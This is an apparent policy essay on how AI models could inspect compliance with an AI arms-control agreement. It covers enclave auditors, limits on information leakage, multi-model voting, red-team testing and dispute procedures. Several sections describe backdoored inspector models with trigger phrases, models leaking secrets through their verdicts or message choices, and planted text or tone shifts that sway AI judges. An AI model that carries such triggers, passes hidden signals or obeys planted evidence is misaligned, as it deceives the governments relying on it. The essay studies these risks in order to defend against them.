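*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested an inspector on evidence of that kind. An AI auditor in a secure enclave answers one party's questions about another party's private files. Before the session, the owner records a hash of every file so that it cannot swap one later. The other party might then ask whether the code contains a particular safety feature. The auditor searches the files, opens the ones it needs and answers True, False, Unsure or Error. A simple filter blocks any other reply. The auditor also writes a full report of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the owner can read it.

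Rowstron took 21 published computer science papers whose code was public and treated the code as private. A second AI system planned the questions. Two were whether the code did what the paper described and whether it produced the paper's results. Three vaguer ones were whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, which is fast enough for an occasional investigation but far too slow for checking a million records a day.

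The first two questions should have produced 42 answers of "yes". Five were different, and Rowstron thinks the auditor was right in those cases. When each set of code was then paired with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

The results on the vaguer questions are less reassuring. When the paper changed, 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed too, although none should have depended on the paper. (Rowstron puts the share below 20%, apparently counting all five questions.) Most of the changed answers involved borderline cases, and many of the questions a treaty would raise are also borderline, such as whether a piece of biology research is defensive.

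A random paper is also an easy mismatch to spot, while a state trying to deceive an inspector would submit something very close to the real thing. In one encouraging case, Rowstron ran the auditor on the project's own unfinished code, and it detected that the code lacked the limits on questions described in the draft paper.

The privacy in these tests was partly simulated. Rowstron emulated the secure enclave, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which ran outside the enclave. A smaller model could run entirely inside it, but Rowstron considers the leading models significantly better at the work. China would be very unlikely to send its secrets to Google, so an AI agreement would need a strong model running inside the sealed facility.

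### How much a short answer can reveal

With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model, but a four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits, and one bit is enough to answer "Does the air force use this site?" The limit also applies to each session separately, so if the files contained a 256-bit encryption key, someone could extract it one bit at a time over seven sessions. The time the auditor takes to answer could also reveal information, so Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after a fixed delay, such as 20 minutes.

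Longer answers from an AI inspector are more likely to leak secrets, even if they look harmless. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj and Kaya (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret and asked for lists of random numbers. The PIN slightly changed which numbers the model tended to pick. With a copy of the model, an attacker could work out which PIN made the observed lists most likely. About 20 lists were enough to recover 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even after the researchers filtered out lists that came close to giving the PIN away. In an AI agreement, both sides might well have a copy of the inspecting model, so a written explanation of a verdict could leak secrets that no human reader would notice.

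Anthropic already uses a related system, Clio, to analyse its customers' conversations with Claude. Staff see only high-level summaries, which help them catch coordinated misuse. Anthropic runs the service that produces these conversations, so Clio does not have to protect their contents from a hostile government. Its summaries contain far more text than a rival inspector could safely receive.

Repeated answers can also reveal more together than they do separately. If a state has to report each week whether it has begun a large training run, a year of reports will show how often its companies start new models. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls "filterability". He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that it does not show how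 a whole inspection system would fare against a state. A state, he notes, could combine the answers with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

### Why someone has to see the secrets

Ideally, no person or machine outside the inspected party would need to see its secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible for fixed calculations, such as checking whether a certain model produced a certain output. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this cannot be done in general when the right answer depends on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test.

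Their proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible secret, and the owner claims to know a row that contains only zeros. In the drug industry, a row might be the structure of a secret molecule, and each zero a test that it passed. A dishonest owner could choose any row and invent perfect results. To catch the lie, the checker would have to look up the real results for that row, but it cannot do this without learning the secret that the row stands for.

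The proof covers even a fairly weak form of privacy, in which the checker may learn part of the secret but cannot recover all of it. It also covers debate, in which two AI systems, at least one of them assumed to be honest, argue against each other before a judge. If both know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, the table argument applies again.

This result concerns methods that must work for every possible question, so some particular questions may still be safe to check. Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around it. If whoever makes the judgement signs each answer digitally, the owner can prove that it holds genuine signed answers without showing them to the checker. For example, a doctor could examine an employee's records and sign the findings, and the employer would receive only a proof that the employee was fit to work. But the doctor still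 sees the records, and the employer has to trust the doctor to sign only honest findings.

Under an AI agreement, an AI inspector could judge data that must stay hidden. If both governments specified exactly which model to use, its verdict would be the result of an ordinary calculation. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that this model had output "True" for the hidden data, though producing the proof would take a lot of computation. The proof would not show that "True" was the correct answer, so the governments would still have to agree on a model whose judgment they both accept.

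### Whose model, and on what terms

In arms control treaties between two countries, the parties have nearly always inspected each other. The United States and China could do the same, each using its own AI model to inspect the other. But a foreign model would work directly on the inspected state's most valuable files, whereas a state can escort human inspectors and keep them out of certain rooms.

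The alternative is a model that both sides can examine. *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third Party Auditing* describes a working prototype that runs an open model, which anyone can download, in a secure enclave. Before the model runs, both parties sign a plan that fixes the model, its instructions, the data it will read and the form of the answer, which can be as short as one bit. Neither party can change the plan without the other's signature. In one example, a company wants to monitor a customer's messages. The model first checks that the company's question falls within a published policy, and only then applies the question to the messages. However, because the model is open, the inspected party can practise deceiving it on a private copy.

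Some of this technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that a Microsoft cloud service lets users check which model, software and instructions it has approved for an enclave. Two companies might accept that arrangement, but two rival states would probably want the inspector to run on computers from each side, as in Cankaya's sealed facility, so that neither had to trust the other's chips or Microsoft's.

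The wording of the instructions also matters. Rowstron's system could be very literal. When asked whether some code would compile, it answered that programs in that language are interpreted, not compiled. Negotiators should test each question on invented cases before they sign the plan, as they would test the agreement's own rules.

Designers should also check how often a model guesses, instead of answering Unsure, when it can't judge a record correctly. Suppose that 1,000 records a day were too unclear for either of two models to judge correctly. A model that guessed 60% of the time would give confident but unfounded verdicts on 600 of them and answer Unsure on the other 400. One that guessed 5% of the time would give only 50 such verdicts, but it would leave 950 records for someone else to resolve. Designers would need to measure these rates on sample treaty cases and decide in advance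 how many Unsure answers they could follow up.

### Hidden loyalties

A government would also worry that a model was secretly built to favor the other side. Someone could train a model to judge accurately unless a particular phrase appeared in the evidence, in which case it would always report that the rules had been kept. Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^32 possible eight-word phrases. Inspecting the model's weights doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can yet work out from them everything the model will do. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem and asks whether random checks could at least deter governments from planting them.

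A disloyal model could also leak secrets through its verdicts. A reader of *Auditor in a Box* describes a model with secret orders to find out whether a company uses a certain training technique. If the company does, the model falsely reports a breach. The company wins its appeal, but the other side has already learned that it uses the technique. The reader thinks leaking a few bits might be acceptable. As a safeguard, the reader suggests using five models from five countries, with a gate that releases only what a majority of them agree on.

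Several models are better than one, but the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose that each honest model catches 90% of breaches, wrongly flags 1% of innocent records and makes its mistakes independently of the others. One disloyal model might then protect a cheater by never flagging anything, or harass an innocent party by flagging everything:

| Models that must flag a record | Breaches caught, all honest | Innocent records flagged, all honest | Breaches caught if one never flags | Innocent records flagged if one always flags |
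|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% | 0% | 1% |
| Either of two | 99% | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.03% | 81% | 2% |

If both sides' models must agree, the inspected party can use its own model to block every finding. If either model is enough, the inspecting party can accuse the other whenever it likes. Adding a third model and requiring any two to agree prevents both kinds of abuse, but the two governments have to find a third country that neither controls to supply it. Combining models also reduces errors less than it would if their errors were independent, because models that learned from much the same text will tend to make the same mistakes.

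Cankaya's sealed facility already has computers from three parties, but if they all run the same disloyal model, they will all return the same disloyal verdict, even if nobody has tampered with them. The parties therefore need different models as well as different computers. Honest models will sometimes disagree about borderline cases, so each disagreement could be a mistake, a sign of disloyalty or a hidden message.

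Inspectors also depend on the evidence they receive. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), AI systems investigating cyberattacks did much worse after one of their four sources of evidence was corrupted. If models from three countries read the same false measurements, they could all be misled.

### When a person should decide

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cankaya's draft doubted that random sampling would favour inspectors so strongly if AI inspectors were judging how models were used, because they would raise many false alarms. The objection is serious because an inspecting party that receives hundreds of mistaken flags a day will struggle to treat any single flag as proof of cheating. Checking compliance with a fixed limit on compute or a list of approved models leaves less room for error.

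Designers have suggested ways to clear some of these flags without revealing the secrets. In the *Auditor in a Box* prototype, the accused party can submit further evidence or propose a fairer question, and the model evaluates either one inside the enclave. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a developer could produce a different, harmless job that sets off the same false alarm. Neither method will help much if the model keeps misinterpreting the evidence.

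People will have to decide the cases that remain. Anthropic has chosen not to connect Clio to any automatic penalties, although a mistake there would affect only a customer's account. An accusation against a nuclear power needs at least as much care. But a person who sees only the word False has nothing to review. In Rowstron's design, the owner of the files can decrypt the auditor's full report, so the inspected state could open it to defend itself. A state that had broken the rules would presumably keep the report closed, so an agreement would have to specify what happens if a state refuses to open it. It might require the state to show the report to a small joint team inside the sealed facility.

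### Biological weapons and nuclear sites

Similar ideas have come up for older treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so outsiders must judge compliance from what they can see. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) proposes using AI to search research papers, purchases, satellite images and other public information for signs of a weapons programme. For instance, software might flag a small veterinary institute that had ordered far more growth medium than its published work would require.

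Using AI systems as inspectors could give governments more leads, but probably not more proof. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 legitimate laboratories, it would produce 200 false leads, and the convention provides no inspectors to follow them up. Annett and colleagues accept that AI cannot replace human judgement when so much depends on the finding. They also want purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit. They think other countries will regard the results as legitimate only if many governments cooperate and agree on standards, since a state accused by a rival's private software could easily dismiss the charge.

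AI would have a simpler job at nuclear sites that inspectors already monitor. The IAEA's cameras record many hours in which nothing happens, and software could pick out the few minutes when a crane moves a fuel container. Inspectors could compare these with the movements the operator declared. The software would not have to judge anyone's intentions, and people could check its work by watching some of the footage it discarded. But it would only cover places where the inspected state has already accepted cameras.

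Nuclear warheads raise the same secrecy problem as AI models, because inspectors need to know that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Engineers have long addressed this with an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements but shows inspectors only a verdict. One American system, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead and releases only "go" or "no go". The parties can inspect all of its hardware and software.

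Some of the latest work uses no software. The device in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) counts neutrons at energies that a chosen material absorbs strongly and at energies that it doesn't. It never records the full pattern, which could reveal the warhead's design, and it has no programmable parts, so neither side has to worry about a hidden program. A language model, with its billions of parameters, could not come close to that standard. But a neutron counter can't show what an AI system was used for, so governments that want to know this may have to accept a lower standard.

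## How AI inspection can be deceived or abused, and how to test it

An AI inspector has to read material that the inspected party produced, which gives that party a chance to influence the verdict. The inspecting party can misuse the same system to learn secrets unrelated to compliance. Designers can reduce both risks, but some remedies interfere with each other, so governments would need test results before relying on them.

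### Evidence written to mislead

Language models do not reliably separate the material they are judging from the instructions they should follow. A party could therefore plant text in its records that tells the inspector to approve them. Rowstron accepts that an inspector cannot avoid such text without also missing real evidence. But the hash records made before the session stop the owner from adapting planted text to the questions. The owner must also sign a log of what the inspector read, so a successful deception leaves proof. The inspector keeps no memory between sessions, so fooling it once doesn't affect the next audit.

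Finding planted text would not prove that the state was cheating, because records of chatbot use contain whatever customers typed, and some customers try to manipulate chatbots for their own reasons.

Stronger models seem to be harder to fool this way. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared AI judges and tested them with planted notes addressed to the evaluator. The accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the text. Against Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, the note succeeded 77.3% of the time.

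Evidence can also mislead an AI inspector without containing any instructions. In the same tests, the researchers rewrote texts in a different tone without changing their content. When the new tone was angry, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running without its reasoning step, gave the same verdict only 9% of the time. Designers can test for this weakness by having a separate program restate each sampled record in neutral language and remove anything addressed to the reader. If the verdict changes, the inspector was responding to something other than the facts, and a person should review the record.

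Stored records offer a further defence because the sealed facility can check them again years later with a better model. Cankaya points out that a cheater would have to anticipate what future software might detect. Suppose misleading evidence fools today's inspector 90% of the time and would fool each of two later models half the time. If their errors were independent, it would fool all three only 23% of the time. The later checks come too late to stop a training run, so they mainly deter a state that expects to stay in the agreement and still have something to lose.

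### A biased inspector

An AI inspector can favour one side even if nobody has sabotaged it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to grade the answers of other models. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. An American AI inspector might therefore overlook faults in American models, and a Chinese one might overlook faults in Chinese models.

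Inspectors can test a model for ordinary bias by swapping the names of institutes. If the model labels the same biology research defensive under an American institute's name and suspicious under a Chinese one's, it should not be used to assess either institute. This test would probably miss a secret trigger, because the trigger need not depend on names.

Random assignment helps more against sabotage. Suppose the parties have approved five models, one of which is secretly loyal to the inspected party, and a random draw decides which model reads each record. If ten of the sampled records show a breach, the chance that the loyal model reads all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. However, the other four models still have to recognise a breach, and they may all miss the same kinds of breach.

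### Inspectors that make the same mistakes

Using several models protects an agreement only if they fail on different records. The chance that two inspectors are both wrong about the same record is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each misses 10% of breaches and ρ is zero, both miss 1%. With ρ = 0.56, both miss 6%.

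The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation, the two-of-three vote described earlier would catch somewhere between 86% and 94% of breaches, not 97%. A second check that should have cut 1,000 false flags a day to about one would leave around 560. (Choosing between two answers is not the same as judging treaty evidence, so the true correlation could be higher or lower.)

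Using models from different countries may not make AI inspectors' errors much more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from American, Chinese and French companies on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the nine were worth about two independent votes. All nine agreed on roughly a third of the items, and were right on about 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models might do better on clear evidence. But AI inspectors are meant for cases that simpler checks can't settle, where the evidence may also be ambiguous.

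The problem seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same across more than 350 models.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with theirs. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Small models may also be easier to fool with planted text, as Qwen3.5-4B was, so a mixed panel could have fewer shared errors but be easier to deceive. A different kind of evidence, such as a power meter reading, seems safer because misleading text can't change it, though it can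 be wrong for many other reasons.

Shared mistakes are hard to count when nobody is allowed to check the records for the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proposes asking two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. In a treaty, the claims might be that a training run stayed within the cap and that the run exceeded it. The sealed facility could report just the number of contradictions.

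This check gives only a minimum count of the errors that models share. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those six errors but misses the four where the models were consistently wrong, so a disloyal model that lied consistently would pass. Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in models' answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes.

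### Hiding among false alarms

An inspecting party that receives 1,000 false flags a day will get used to dismissing them, and a cheater can hide among them by keeping its breaches few. If its breaches add 30 flags a day, the daily total still looks normal, because it typically varies by about 32 by chance. Over 30 days, however, the extra 900 flags would stand out, because they are about five times the typical variation in a monthly total.

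That works only if the inspecting party knows the normal rate accurately. If its estimate could be off by 5%, or 1,500 flags a month, the extra 900 could be estimation error. The parties should measure the rate before the agreement takes effect and again whenever they change the inspector. A cheater might try to inflate the rate during these measurements. In a mutual agreement, though, the same inspector also reads the other side's records, and an unexplained difference between similar sites is a reason to investigate further.

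Random selection makes it risky for a violator to count on having its breaches dismissed as innocent. If investigators choose 20 of the 1,030 flags at random each day and examine them properly, they have a 45% chance of drawing at least one real breach on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. Neither party should be able to remove a flag from the draw by offering an innocent explanation.

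Scher and Thiergart consider some human review of flagged records critical because the software will make mistakes, but they warn that it may be hard to do without leaking secrets. Reviewers can also be careless. *Learning from AVA* (2026), about an AI research tool for policy and development work, warns that users are likely to skip checking altogether if it takes too much effort. A reviewer with 20 flags a day is more likely to read them properly than one with 1,000. Adding planted violations to the flagged records would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

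### When better analysis makes agreement harder

The inspecting party can also abuse the system, and it doesn't have to break any rules to do so. It can simply analyse what it receives more thoroughly than the other side expected. Daley argued in August 2026 that this could set off a feedback loop:

1. Better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. Records of chip failures, for example, may reveal how reliable a country's computing is.
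2. The inspected state has to assume the worst about what its rival could learn, now or later, so it hands over less.
3. With less data, the inspecting party is less sure about compliance. Better analysis makes up for some of the loss, but it also makes it harder to limit what else the data give away.
4. Politicians, security agencies and officials whose consent the agreement needs use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
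5. Meeting that standard takes more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for an agreement. The argument builds on the older trade-off between access and secrecy, but treats improving the monitor as part of the problem. Each step is plausible, and several occurred during the test-ban talks, though Daley gives no example of the complete loop. Harack is more hopeful and expects new verification tools to make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

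### Whether short answers break the loop

The loop starts with data that the other side can analyse. If the data never leave the sealed facility and the inspecting party receives only True, False, Unsure or Error, its best analysts have very little to work with. Forty such answers can carry at most 80 bits, however good AI becomes. This is a strong reply to Daley where the contents of files are concerned.

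An inspector can still leak information through its choice between acceptable answers. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, let a small model select its messages from 16 candidate responses in a simple routing task. A decoder recovered one private bit in each of 8,192 rounds, while the model's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.6%. An outside observer would have seen nothing wrong. A verdict gives the inspector fewer choices, but in a borderline case both False and Unsure may be defensible, and a disloyal model could choose between them to pass on a secret. It would not have that choice on a question with only one defensible answer.

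Failed sessions can also reveal information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that exchanges between AI systems can stay accurate while disclosing more and more, and it recommends counting what aborted sessions reveal towards the total. The inspector's questions can reveal information to the inspected party too. Under Rowstron's design, that party can read the full log, so it might learn from a pointed question about one building what the other side's spies have found.

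Some evidence has to come from outside the facility, such as measurements of chips' power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that these measurements reveal nothing about a model's contents or data, but over several months they show how busy a country's chips are, the kind of pattern that worries Daley. An agreement also cannot limit what intelligence agencies conclude from other sources.

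Short answers may even increase doubt. A critic who distrusts the inspector can't learn anything from the word "True" and will probably ask to see the reasoning behind it, which requires more access. Restricting the answers therefore slows the loop but doesn't stop it, and Daley expects no more than that from his own proposals. Supporters of an agreement could answer such critics better if they could show how often the inspector is wrong.

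### Inflating and understating doubt

Real uncertainty makes it easy for both sides of a domestic debate to mislead. Daley thinks this is easier for opponents, since they can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Some of their objections will be what he calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", but others will expose real defects.

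*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) offers evidence both for and against the reliability of AI monitoring. The study searched simulated power readings for the rhythmic power use that training produces. When nobody tried to hide the training, its method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It also tested eight ways of disguising a run. Seven failed, but the eighth hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations.

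An opponent could accurately quote the 73% without mentioning that the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, or that the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute in small-scale tests. A supporter could accurately quote the 96% without mentioning that it applies only to operators who aren't hiding anything, that all the data were simulated, or that the method raises false alarms. If the 1% rate applies to each five-minute observation, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day.

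Claims about inspection are easier to exaggerate when they combine several checks. If one inspector misses 10% of breaches and another misses 5%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It would be 0.5% if their errors were independent, which a supporter can assume without saying so. An opponent can assume the full 5%, which would mean that the first inspector misses every breach the second one misses. Only testing both inspectors on the same cases can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

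### A test programme

Daley wants tests with threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. A threat model is a description of what the cheater knows and can do. If the inspector is an open model, the threat model should assume that the cheater has a private copy to practise on. Agreeing on the threat model first makes it harder for critics to assume a stronger cheater after seeing the results, or for supporters to assume a weaker one.

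Independent red teams would then try to deceive the inspector by planting violations among ordinary records. The people running the inspector should not know which records are planted, and those records must look ordinary because recent models often suspect they are being tested. A secure enclave like the one in the Google DeepMind pilot could keep the test cases secret from the inspector's developer. One of that pilot's testers, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, was the only party to decrypt and grade its results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

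How many planted violations would show that an inspector detects at least 90%? If its true rate were only 90%, it would catch 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 independent cases is therefore enough for 95% confidence. But a good inspector will often fail so small a test. One that really catches 95% of violations has only a 23% chance of a perfect score. Larger tests can allow some misses:

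| Planted violations | Misses allowed | Chance that an inspector with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |

About 200 planted violations is a sensible minimum, and they should not all be variations on one idea. But if the red team plants ten violations of each of 20 kinds, an inspector that misses every violation of one kind and catches all the others will miss only ten of the 200 and pass the test. A cheater who discovered this would use only that kind. The parties would therefore need around 200 cases for each kind of violation that matters.

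Testing for false alarms takes more records but less ingenuity than testing detection. If an inspector flags none of about 3,000 honest records, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. They should publish the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate, because an inspector can reach 100% detection by flagging everything.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. It also noted that nobody had systematically tested whether programs that classify chips' work could withstand deliberate evasion. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues published false-alarm rates and evasion test results for power readings, along with the overhead of the one disguise that worked. Their reporting is a good model for other studies, though real data centres may be messier than the simulated ones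 they used.

Leakage needs separate tests. A red team could hide a random yes-or-no secret in each of 100 sets of files, ask every question the rules allow over many sessions, and then guess the secrets. Random guessing would get about 50 right, so 59 or more correct guesses would be fairly good evidence of a leak. The team should also be allowed to use response times, failed sessions and public information when guessing.

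A failed search for leaks is weak evidence that there are none. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that leaks from certifying that no permitted prompt leaks more than a set amount, and measures what searches with limited budgets miss. This is another reason to limit the number and form of answers. The 80-bit limit holds even against tricks that no red team has thought of.

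Tests cannot guarantee how often an AI inspector will catch cheating, because a state that plans to cheat will keep its best deception out of them, and an intelligence agency that has found a way to deceive the inspector may prefer to save it. The published detection rate is therefore likely to be too high for the most capable cheaters. It would help to offer outside teams prizes for deceiving the inspector, and to repeat the tests whenever anyone changes it.

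Publishing every successful deception would teach cheaters how to deceive inspectors. Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust, or one with security clearance, should run the sensitive tests and release only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. He also notes that the seismic experts who helped prepare for the later nuclear test ban worked for two decades, which is far too slow for AI. He proposes short cycles of exercises, which each country could start on its own before the two governments have agreed on anything.

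## Deciding whether a breach has occurred and responding to it

An AI inspector can only report that something looks wrong, however well it does in tests. Governments still have to decide whether it was a breach and how to respond, probably while the accused state denies it. No court or stronger power can force the United States or China to accept a verdict, but the two countries can settle many smaller questions in advance, such as how quickly each must answer a complaint and how to interpret a refusal.

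### From a mismatch to a response

Suppose inspectors pick a hash record from a declared site, and the data that the inspected party produces don't match it. A disk may have failed, a technician may have sent the wrong file, or someone may be hiding a forbidden training run. A sensible procedure would start with the cheapest way of telling these apart:

| Step | Who decides | Time | If the inspected party refuses |
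|---|---|---|---|
| Technical check | Technicians from both sides | 2 days | The mismatch counts as unexplained and goes to the governments |
| Request for explanation | The inspecting party | 5 days | The inspecting party can ask for a visit |
| Closer inspection | A body named in the agreement | 2 days to decide, 1 day to open the site | The refusal is itself a breach |
| Finding | The same body, or each government if the body is deadlocked | 4 days, including the visit | The inspecting party publishes its own finding |
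| Response | Each government, from a list agreed in advance | At once, if the step is reversible | The next step on the list follows |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself and one day to give inspectors access. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation, which Scher and colleagues halved because AI changes so quickly. While inspectors wait to enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches would stop a lorry full of chips but might miss a model, which fits on a few disks in a coat pocket. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

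The other times in the table are guesses. Together the steps take 14 days, which is about the longest governments can wait if a forbidden run lasts six weeks.

The penalty for refusing a visit has to be at least as severe as the penalty for being found guilty, or guilty states will refuse. But innocent states sometimes refuse too, as Iraq did when inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by letting the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, provided it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. At a data centre, the state might offer to run the inspectors' checks inside the sealed facility.

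### How much evidence a response needs

A single flag is weak evidence of a breach. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is hiding a forbidden run, and that monitoring flags 90% of real runs but raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. After one flag, the chance that the rival is cheating is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If a second check with the same error rates also raises a flag, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to 87%.

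Whether 27% is enough depends on the response. Let W be the harm done by responding against an innocent state, and M the harm done by ignoring a guilty one. On average, a response is worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds

W/(W + M).

Suppose the harm of not responding to a real breach is M = 50, and W is the harm of responding when there was no breach. Asking for an explanation does little harm to an innocent state, so if W = 1, a 2% chance of a breach justifies asking. Suspending the agreement might have W = 50 and require a 50% chance. Bombing a data centre might have W = 2,000 and require a 98% chance, which is more certainty than even two agreeing checks provide.

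With these numbers, governments would ask questions after one flag, might suspend the agreement after two, and would never come close to attacking. But a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead will set M much higher. With M = 6,000, the threshold for an attack falls to 25%, and a single flag is enough to meet it. The procedure therefore has to produce better evidence before frightened leaders act on the first flag.

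### Who judges

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss complaints under their first missile treaties. Delegates met in private and cleared up a number of ambiguous cases, but the commission could decide nothing unless both sides agreed. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inland, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished, but a forbidden AI training run would have ended years before the admission.

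An international secretariat can reach a finding that the accused state rejects. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, partly on the strength of American intelligence. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. Other countries had good reason to trust the agency's finding, but the agency could not enforce it.

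Each state can also judge for itself whether another has breached an agreement, as the United States did when it accused Russia of building a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Nobody can veto such a finding. However, the United States published little of its evidence for several years, so other countries largely had to trust its claim.

The draft treaty combines all three. Its council, made up of the United States and China, appoints and can dismiss the head of a technical body. That body passes everything it collects, unfiltered, to both governments, which also run their own verification.

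The draft's weakest point is its voting rule. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either power can veto a visit to its own territory. Because the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, each could presumably also block a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. An AI agreement could let either power order a visit unless both agree to cancel it, and the limit of 20 a year would prevent harassment. This seems a much better rule, though governments might still be too cautious to use it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

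### Who could act as guarantor

Some peace settlements rely on a guarantor stronger than the parties, but no such power exists for the United States and China. The two could act as guarantors towards everyone else. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that an agreement between them could bring in their respective allies. They would still need a substitute for a guarantor to hold each other to the agreement.

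The simplest response to a breach is reciprocal suspension, in which each side stops keeping its promises if the other does. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld its own missile data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads, so the response was proportionate and easy to reverse. Similarly, if a state caught its rival training a model that exceeded a cap, an AI agreement could allow that state to train one model of the same size.

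The injured state can suspend the agreement without anyone else's approval, and the threat is credible because that state will probably want to resume training anyway. But suspension is one of Iklé's "restorative" measures, so the cheater loses little except the agreement itself. The cheater may also keep a head start. If inspectors discover a six-week run in its fourth week and the governments take two weeks to respond, the rival's run begins just as the cheater's ends. And if both sides signed because they feared losing control of AI, answering one dangerous training run with another increases that danger.

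States that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could put pressure on both the United States and China. But they depend on the United States for their security, so they are not neutral. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that nine governments agreed in November to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. China would be unlikely to trust a member of that group to judge its complaints against the United States.

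An embargo also works slowly. A state that has a million chips and adds 500,000 a year loses nothing on the first day. After a year, it has a third fewer chips than it would have had without the embargo, but it could have completed eight six-week training runs in that time.

### What the American chip rules can and cannot do

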